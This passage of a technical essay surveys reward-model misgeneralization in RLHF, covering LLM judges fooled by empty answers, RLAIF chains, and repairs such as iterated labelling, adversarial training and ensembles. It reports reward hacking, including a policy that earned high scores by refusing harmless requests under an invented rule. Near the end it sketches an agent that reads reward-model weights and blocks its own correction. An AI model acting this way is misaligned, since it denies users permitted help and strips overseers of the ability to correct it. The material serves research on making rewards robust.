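The DPO paper also left open how its policies generalize off distribution compared with policies trained on an explicit reward. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how the two kinds of reward model generalize. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. The models differed only in how they computed an answer's score. An explicit model uses the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while an implicit one uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

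One suspected reason for the implicit models' weakness was that they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the puzzle of finding a closed route that visits every point of a network exactly once, which is easier to check than to solve. The implicit models identified the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models. The implicit models could not write a single valid route, so learning to recognize good answers evidently did not require learning to write them.

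The next experiment used prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. The researchers wrote four agreeing answers, marked as preferred, and four disagreeing ones. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, so they almost always preferred the disagreeing answer.

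This can happen because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one. If training makes one way of agreeing more likely, it can make other ways of agreeing less likely, and reducing the probability of one form of disagreement can increase that of another. Razin and colleagues derive this effect under the simplifying assumption that the network's internal representations stay fixed. The experiments, which did not fix them, showed the same pattern.

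On ordinary datasets, the differences were smaller and did not always favour the explicit models. The table gives average accuracy across six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training comparisons | Test comparisons | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same test pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
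| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse when the wording changed, but after training on chat they did ten points better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for that advantage to future work. Both models in each pair used the same comparisons, so their different errors came from the form of the reward model. However, the study measures ranking accuracy, which the 2024 results suggest is a poor predictor of how good the policy is.

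### Language models as judges

A developer can also ask a general language model to grade the policy's answers against written instructions. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which such a judge received each question with its correct solution and decided whether the policy's answer matched. The run collapsed when the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of generic introduction, which the judge kept marking as correct.

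Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten answers with no content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted 66% of them on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted less than 1%. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than smaller ones from the same family.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) argue that how often a judge errs matters less than whether the policy can learn to cause the error. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing a particular word, and the policy's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

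*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed for studying this process, in which researchers add known biases to a judge and observe when the policy starts to exploit them. In one such experiment, Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of eight added biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. Policies took longer to exploit biases that were less entangled with the task.

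A judge that misapplies correct criteria may be misgeneralizing in the same sense as a reward model, depending on how developers made it. Judges that learn from labelled examples misgeneralize in exactly this sense. Zhao and colleagues took a dataset of 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 answers cut off after the first sentence, all marked wrong. Judges trained on the enlarged dataset accepted almost none of the empty answers, including kinds absent from the training data, and still agreed closely with people on ordinary ones. The original examples evidently didn't determine how an empty answer should be graded.

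A general model that is only prompted to give rewards has not been fitted to comparisons for the task, so the definition of reward model misgeneralization doesn't strictly apply. Its mistake is still a generalization failure in a broad sense, since it applies what it learned elsewhere to a new instruction and gets the result wrong. The effect on the policy is the same, because it is trained on a wrong reward even though the developers' criteria were right.

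Written criteria make it easier to separate the judge's mistakes from the developers'. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models then checked the same answers against the same list. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied but the whole panel rejected.

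With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits in medicine that were rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. The rise in rejected credits came from changes in the policy's answers, as with a frozen reward model.

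The better judge solved only part of the problem. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. About 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded an answer for including something, and little of it penalized errors or padding. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

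A judge could apply those criteria perfectly and still reward worse answers. That would be a specification error by whoever wrote the criteria, which corresponds to evaluator error in the ordinary two-level account. The panel also consists of language models, so it may share some of the judges' blind spots.

### A chain with three models

In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF, a language model replaces the human evaluators. In the standard version, a labeler model compares answers, its labels train a reward model, and the reward model trains the policy. Lee and colleagues found that adding the labeler model does not necessarily make the policy visibly worse. People preferred an RLAIF policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and preferred those of a policy trained on human labels to the starting model's 73% of the time. When people compared the two trained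 policies directly, they preferred each about equally often.

A chain of models adds another step where errors can arise. Suppose a labeler model learned from correct human comparisons in which the right answer had 200 words and cited a source, while the wrong one had 100 words and no citation. The labeler learned to prefer citations. It then labels new answers, some of which contain invented citations. The answers with citations again have 200 words and the others 100, and the reward model learns from these labels to score by length.

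The table gives each model's scores, with constant offsets removed, and the optimal policies for $\beta = 1$.

| Answer | Reference policy | True reward | Labeler's score | Reward model's score | Policy trained on reward model | Policy trained on labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 words, no citation | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| Correct, 200 words, real citation | 30% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6.7% | 63.5% |
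| Wrong, 200 words, invented citation | 9% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Wrong, 500 words, no citation | 1% | 0 | 0 | 8 | 89.5% | 0.3% |

Write $r_L$ for the labeler's score. The error in the learned reward is then the sum of two differences:

$$\hat r - r^* = (\hat r - r_L) + (r_L - r^*).$$

The labeler causes the whole 2-point error on the invented citation. This is a generalization failure for the labeler, which learned the wrong rule from correct comparisons, and a specification failure for the reward model, which reproduced the wrong labels it was trained on. The reward model causes the whole 8-point error on the 500-word answer, and this error becomes part of the policy's training objective. An evaluator error for one model can therefore be a misgeneralization by the model before it in the chain.

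In this example, removing the reward model and letting the labeler score the policy's answers directly would raise the share of correct answers from 6.7% to 63.5%. The true reward would give 76.0%, and the remaining gap is due to the labeler. Lee and colleagues tried this shorter chain because a reward model becomes outdated as the policy's answers change. 60% of the time, people preferred the shorter chain's summaries to those from a standard chain with a labeler of the same size. But the shorter chain's labeler also rated answers from 1 to 10 instead of comparing them, so the improvement may not come only from removing the reward model.

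The shorter chain also has a disadvantage. The policy can find and exploit the labeler's errors when the labeler supplies the rewards itself, whereas in the standard chain the labeler sees only a fixed set of answers. The collapsed run that Zhao and colleagues describe used the shorter chain.

### When errors pass down the chain

There is mixed evidence for the claim, made in Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking, that a reward learned from AI feedback inherits the supervising model's blind spots. Zhao and colleagues tested a judge trained on labels from Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen2.5-72B itself accepted 51% of the empty answers to general questions, while its student accepted only 0.1%, though on another benchmark the student accepted up to about 11% of some kinds of empty answer. The teacher had labelled ordinary answers, on which it was presumably more reliable, and from those labels the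 student learned to judge empty answers better than the teacher did.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a chain of models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge, graded answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges on these grades, then used those judges to train policies. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's reasoning.

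Most policies trained with judges that scored immediately eventually got the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. The error arose in the step from the gold judge to its student, as with the 500-word answer in the table.

The policies trained by reasoning judges also scored highly with the gold judge. A policy built on Llama 3.1 8B earned its high scores by refusing harmless requests, inventing a rule that forbade them and adding text that praised its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them followed this pattern. GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the chain, preferred the policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time.

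The trained judge now agreed with the gold judge about these answers, and both were wrong. The failure now lay in the difference between the gold judge's ratings and what people want. The usual test of a judge, its agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers, did little to predict this. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning did slightly better on that test than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that trained this policy. Reasoning judges that had not imitated the gold judge's reasoning produced the ordinary failure instead. Close imitation may therefore have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its strengths, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

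### Where developers can catch the errors

Developers can check a chain at each point where one model's judgements are passed to the next, starting with the labels. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that AI labels agreed well with people on some types of prompt but had notable deficiencies on others, so an average over all prompts can hide a serious weakness. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the two answers influenced AI labelers, especially small ones, and corrected for this by asking twice, with the order reversed the second time.

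Even a perfect annotator's labels can produce a flawed reward model, as happened in a small simulation in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024). To catch such errors, developers can have the labeler score the policy's latest answers and compare those scores with the reward model's. This check needs no human work and would immediately flag the 500-word answer in the table, but it would miss the invented citation because the labeler and the reward model score it the same way.

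Only a judgement from outside the chain can catch an error that all its models share. Another language model is the cheapest outside judge, but it can share the error too. GPT-4.1 approved the same false refusals as the gold judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that their combined verdicts were worth about two independent votes. Liu and colleagues found the false refusals by reading the policy's answers themselves.

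## Repairs to the reward model and limits on the policy

Developers who find that a policy is exploiting its reward model can correct the scores or limit how far the policy optimizes them. In the three-answer length example, correcting the scores helps much more. If the reward model keeps its length rule, the best KL penalty ($\beta \approx 2.7$) gives the correct answer 51% of the time, up from 39% before training. If developers correct the score of the long wrong answer, a policy trained with $\beta = 1$ gives the correct answer 83% of the time. Limiting the policy takes less work, though, because it needs no new judgements from evaluators.

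### Labelling the policy's new answers

The most direct repair is to have evaluators judge the current policy's answers. In *iterated RLHF*, the latest policy writes pairs of answers, evaluators compare them, and developers fit a new reward model and train a policy on it. Then they repeat the cycle.

In the length example, comparing B, the correct answer, with C, the long wrong one, exposes the error. Two random answers from the reference policy form this pair 0.8% of the time. The policy trained with $\beta = 1$ exploits the error, so two of its answers form the pair about 16% of the time, or about twenty times as often.

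In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this process with a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter reward models. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in place of the evaluators. The researchers compared three ways of using the accumulated labels: pooling all of them, keeping only the latest round's, and drawing a fixed-size sample from every round.

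In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such divergences under all three methods. Two of the methods used no more comparisons than the first round, so a larger dataset can't explain the whole improvement. Pooling worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200, and Wolf and colleagues attribute its lead to its larger dataset.

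The length example suggests another reason to keep old comparisons. In the new pairs, the correct answer is usually the shorter one. A reward model fitted only to those pairs could learn that shorter is better and overrate the wrong answers of 100 words. The old and new pairs together rule out both length rules, but a preference for answers of about 200 words still fits every pair. The next policy may therefore give wrong answers of that length, and developers will need another round.

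In the experiment, too, some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method the researchers tried, and most methods improved little after the third. Starting each round's policy from the original model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy did not recover after overoptimizing in the second round. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady gains on average but did not fix the worst runs.

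The labels in this experiment were correct by construction. With real evaluators, each round also gives the policy another chance to find answers that people misjudge. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

### Searching for errors before the policy finds them

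Adversarial training looks for a reward model's errors deliberately. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy to produce answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. For a target model $\hat r_1$ and a second model $\hat r_2$, the attacking policy's reward is

$$\hat r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, \hat r_2(x,y),$$

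with $\lambda$ typically above 1, provided that $\hat r_1$ scores the answer above the starting model's average for that prompt. Answers that miss this threshold always earn less. The researchers keep the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each one with an ordinary answer of above-average score, mark the ordinary answer as preferred, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons. Then they train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again.

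The attacks worked on three leading reward models of the time. Human judges confirmed that the attacking answer was worse than an ordinary one, despite its higher score, in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model and in 83% and 79% for two NVIDIA models. Training a policy for too long against the same reward models produced such answers in only 18% to 24% of cases. One reward model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

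After two rounds of adversarial training, the attacks stopped working. Policies trained on the repaired reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones. The repaired model scored 84.0 on RewardBench and the ordinary one 83.3, a gap that barely reflects how much more robust the repaired model was. In a test with a gold model, the best policy was only slightly better than before, so the main gain was that training stayed stable for longer.

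Bukharin and colleagues estimate that the method takes about three times as much compute as standard RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another. No person labels the added pairs; the method assumes that an answer is bad if it is unfamiliar and the second model gives it a low score. If both models had learned to score by length, their scores for C would agree, and the attack would miss it.

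### Combining several reward models

An *ensemble* scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results, so that one model's mistake counts for less. Suppose five reward models score the answers in the length example. If one learned length and four learned correctness, the average score of C is 3.6, below B's 4, and the optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ gives the correct answer 82% of the time. If three learned length, the policy is correct 61% of the time. If all five did, it is correct 9% of the time, the same as with a single model that learned length.

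How often reward models share an error therefore matters. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and made five reward models from each. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of sixteen answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, and they overrated each other's top choices.

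Training on comparisons leaves each reward model's scores for a prompt free to shift by a constant, so one model might score every answer ten points higher than the others do. The minimum or median of the models' scores would then mean little. Before combining scores, the researchers therefore added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

On Reddit summaries, choosing the best of many candidates with a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of reward models from one pretraining run won 87.3%, and an ensemble from five runs won 90%, according to a larger reward model. But some faults remained with every ensemble. Policies trained to be helpful put about half their answers in list form, although lists made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled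 in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push a policy into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way, so disagreement within the ensemble doesn't reveal the error.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this limit in a formula. Split each model's error into a part $c$ that all $J$ models share and a part $u$ of its own, independent of the rest. The variance of the averaged error and the expected disagreement $D$ among the models are then

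$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

If both parts have a variance of 1, going from one model to five lowers the error variance from 2 to 1.2, but adding more models can never lower it below 1. The shared part does not affect how much the models disagree, and Afrin and Shihab also prove that it cannot be detected from the scores alone. If every model overrates an answer by three points, the scores are the same as if the answer were three points better, so distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

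In one test, five judges scored a very small language model's answers to school mathematics problems. Averaging all five judges' scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge, and no more sophisticated weighting reliably beat the plain average. The average still chose a correct answer for only 10% of problems, although about 37% had one among the 32 candidates. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the same kind of problem against a panel of language models had a smoother reward curve than with one evaluator, but late in training the panel's reward kept rising while true accuracy fell.

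### A reward model that reads the policy's internal states

Retraining a whole reward model after every policy update would take too much compute. Huang and colleagues, who observed the policy that learned to apologize, propose a lighter method called R2M. It gives the reward model access to the policy's *hidden states*, the numbers that the policy computes internally for each token. An added module picks out relevant information from these states and mixes it into the reward model's representation of the answer, with a weight that grows during training. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, treats the first as preferred to the second, and trains only the added module and the final scoring layer.

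With a Llama policy, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% under ordinary training to 34.5% and made the answers 8% shorter. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, the win rate was 25.4%, so the states seem to carry useful information.

However, R2M gets no new judgements from evaluators and labels the data for its updates using its own scores. In the length example, it would label C the winner and A the loser, and the update would strengthen the length rule. The method can improve a reward model whose extreme scores are mostly in the right order, but it has no way to correct one that ranks a worthless answer first. Higher accuracy on ordinary comparisons can't show whether the reward model makes this error, because those comparisons may contain no answers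 like C.

### Penalties, early stopping and pessimism

A KL penalty limits the harm from every kind of reward error, including errors nobody has noticed. But Kwa and colleagues proved that it can fail altogether if the errors have heavy tails. Eisenstein and colleagues add that it does not address the reward model's errors directly. It also restricts good changes as much as bad ones, and they point out that developers want the policy to move away from the reference when the improvement is real.

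Stopping training early has much the same effect as a KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked no better. To choose when to stop, developers need a measure of quality that does not depend on the reward model. If they get it by having people judge the policy's recent answers, they can also use those judgments to repair the reward model.

A pessimistic objective changes what the policy maximizes. In *distributionally robust optimization*, developers assume that the true reward lies within some distance of the learned one and choose the policy that does best in the worst case. Wang and colleagues, who called reward error "decision-dependent", argue that this is too cautious. They minimize worst-case regret instead, comparing the policy under each plausible reward with the best policy for that same reward. If the errors on all answers to a prompt add up to at most $\delta$,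 the two objectives are

$$\max_\pi \Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \delta \max_y \pi(y)\Big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\pi \Big(\delta + \max_y\big(\hat r(y) - \delta\,\pi(y)\big) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]\Big).$$

The first objective penalizes a policy for relying on any single answer, whatever the answer's score. The second mainly keeps the policy from neglecting an answer that the reward model scores highly.

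In their experiment, the policy had half a billion parameters, and the reward model used to train it agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method's largest improvement in gold score at any point in training.

| Method | Peak gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| Ordinary training (GRPO) | 1.27 |
| Ensemble, average minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
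| Ensemble, plain average | 0.94 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

The successful version raises $\delta$ as the policy's KL divergence from the reference grows, instead of penalizing the divergence as is usual, so that training relies less on the scores when they are more likely to be wrong. Even so, at its peak the learned reward had risen by 2.53, well over the real gain.

The regret method does well when the reward model mostly ranks answers correctly, but in the length example the reward model wrongly ranks C first. With $\delta = 8$, the exact size of the error on C, and no reference policy, the optimal policy under the worst-case reward objective chooses B and C equally often. Under the regret objective, it chooses C 87.5% of the time because that objective relies on the reward model's ranking. Neither objective can identify B as the best answer, since the scores don't contain that information.

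### Using conflicts to decide what to label

A low probability under the original model combined with a high score from the reward model is a warning sign, and C has both. Developers could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the two models disagree. But the reward model is sometimes right, and the penalty would then block the correction that training is supposed to make.

In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) look for prompts on which the reward model and the policy disagree. They sample several answers to each prompt, put the reward model's scores and the policy's log-probabilities on a common scale, and measure the difference for each answer. An evaluator relabels the prompts with the largest conflicts, and the researchers retrain the reward model on the new labels before training the policy.

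On a helpfulness task, a policy trained without new labels had an average gold score of −2.32. Labelling randomly chosen answers raised this to 1.03, and labelling the same number of high-conflict answers raised it to 3.36. The ordering was the same on a safety task. The labels came from the gold model that also did the final grading, but labels from GPT-4o worked about as well.

The method can send an error for labelling only after sampling it. With eight answers per prompt, it would sample C for only 8% of the prompts in the length example. Some conflicts also matter more than others, and the score alone does not distinguish a useful correction from a mistake.

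### Keeping a trusted reward up to date

Jan Leike, who proposed reward modeling with colleagues in 2018, argues in *What is inner alignment?* that developers can reduce inner alignment problems to problems they already have to solve for outer alignment. If a policy turns out to pursue the wrong goal in a new situation, and developers have a reward they trust there, they can train the policy in that situation until it behaves correctly. Consistent with this, the CoinRun agents improved after training on a few levels with moved coins.

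Under Leike's conditions, developers must be able to evaluate what the policy is doing and must notice when its inputs have changed. Where mistakes are costly, the policy must avoid dangerous actions until the update is complete. Developers must also update a learned reward quickly enough, and Leike cites the frozen reward models in Atari as a warning. The policy can speed up the change in its own inputs. In one of Leike's examples, a model that plays board games with people drives some of them away with toxic language, and those who remain invent games whose rules it misunderstands.

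With a learned reward, the argument has to hold for the reward model as well as the policy. For example, the policy that never saw questions with long answers in training gives wrong 500-word answers to them after release, and training it on those questions with the length-based reward model would reinforce the mistake. Developers first have to make the reward model trustworthy on the new questions, which requires correct judgements of answers to them. The policy's generalization problem therefore reduces to getting evaluators to judge new cases correctly and in time.

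### Exploits that an agent plans in advance

The weakest part of the argument for retraining is the assumption that it will correct the reward model in time. Retraining relies on the policy trying an exploit first, so that evaluators can see the result and improve the reward model. An agent that can plan may work out an exploit from its understanding of the world without trying it first. If carrying out that plan causes immediate and irreversible harm, the evaluators' labels will come too late to prevent it.

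An agent might gain access to the reward model's weights, compute which situations would receive extreme scores, and look for actions that bring them about. It might also predict that developers will correct the reward model once they notice. A correction would lower the agent's expected score under the current reward model, so the agent would have a reason to prevent it. None of this requires a hidden goal, since the agent may just be pursuing the learned reward.

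This objection has little force for a chatbot whose worst answer is a long wrong one, since evaluators can read the answer afterwards, but it is serious for agents that act in the world. Leike's condition about safe exploration covers these agents in principle but does not specify how to explore safely.

Reward models may become robust enough as they grow more capable, but this is a demanding standard because the agent can search the whole space of possible outcomes for a single overrated one. The reward model could also judge plans as well as results and penalize any plan that involves manipulating the scores, but the agent would then have a reason to find plans that the reward model fails to recognize as manipulation.

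A third approach is to detect unfamiliar outcomes and penalize them or halt. Detecting an unfamiliar outcome is easier than modeling reward because it doesn't require judging how good the outcome is. But the penalty changes the objective. Developers don't want to avoid everything new, and an agent penalized for novelty might act to keep the world from changing. In the length example, a detector that blocked every 500-word answer would remove C and also any excellent answer of that length.

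Detectors that rely on disagreement between reward models also work poorly on ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with gold scores on adversarial answers but only −0.05 on ordinary ones. Strong disagreement was a good sign of a bad answer, but mild disagreement was almost uninformative, so penalizing disagreement throughout training would mostly add noise. Disagreement is better used to flag extreme cases, though it cannot detect errors that all the models share.

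### Choosing a remedy

The reward model's scores are the policy's objective, so when the reward model has misgeneralized, developers fix the objective by getting the reward model to generalize better from the evaluators' judgements. They can do this by adding comparisons between B and C.

Either label can mislead a developer who hears only half of the diagnosis. "Outer misalignment" might suggest writing clearer instructions for the evaluators. In the length example they already chose correctly every time, so clearer instructions would produce the same labels and the same reward model. "Inner misalignment" might suggest training the policy on more varied prompts, which would only give it more occasions to write long wrong answers. The source of the error is a better guide:

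| Remedy | Evaluators were wrong | Reward model misgeneralized | Policy misgeneralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give evaluators better instructions or information | Helps, once they relabel | No effect | No effect |
| Have the same evaluators compare the policy's new answers, and retrain the reward model | Reinforces their error | Helps | No effect until the policy trains again |
| Train the policy in more varied situations | Spreads the wrong objective | Exposes more of the reward model's errors | Helps, if the reward is right there |

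Developers who don't know which column describes their case can ask the three diagnostic questions, starting with whether evaluators prefer the policy's highest-scoring answers to ordinary ones. If the evaluators prefer the ordinary answers, developers can add the new comparisons directly to the reward model's training data.
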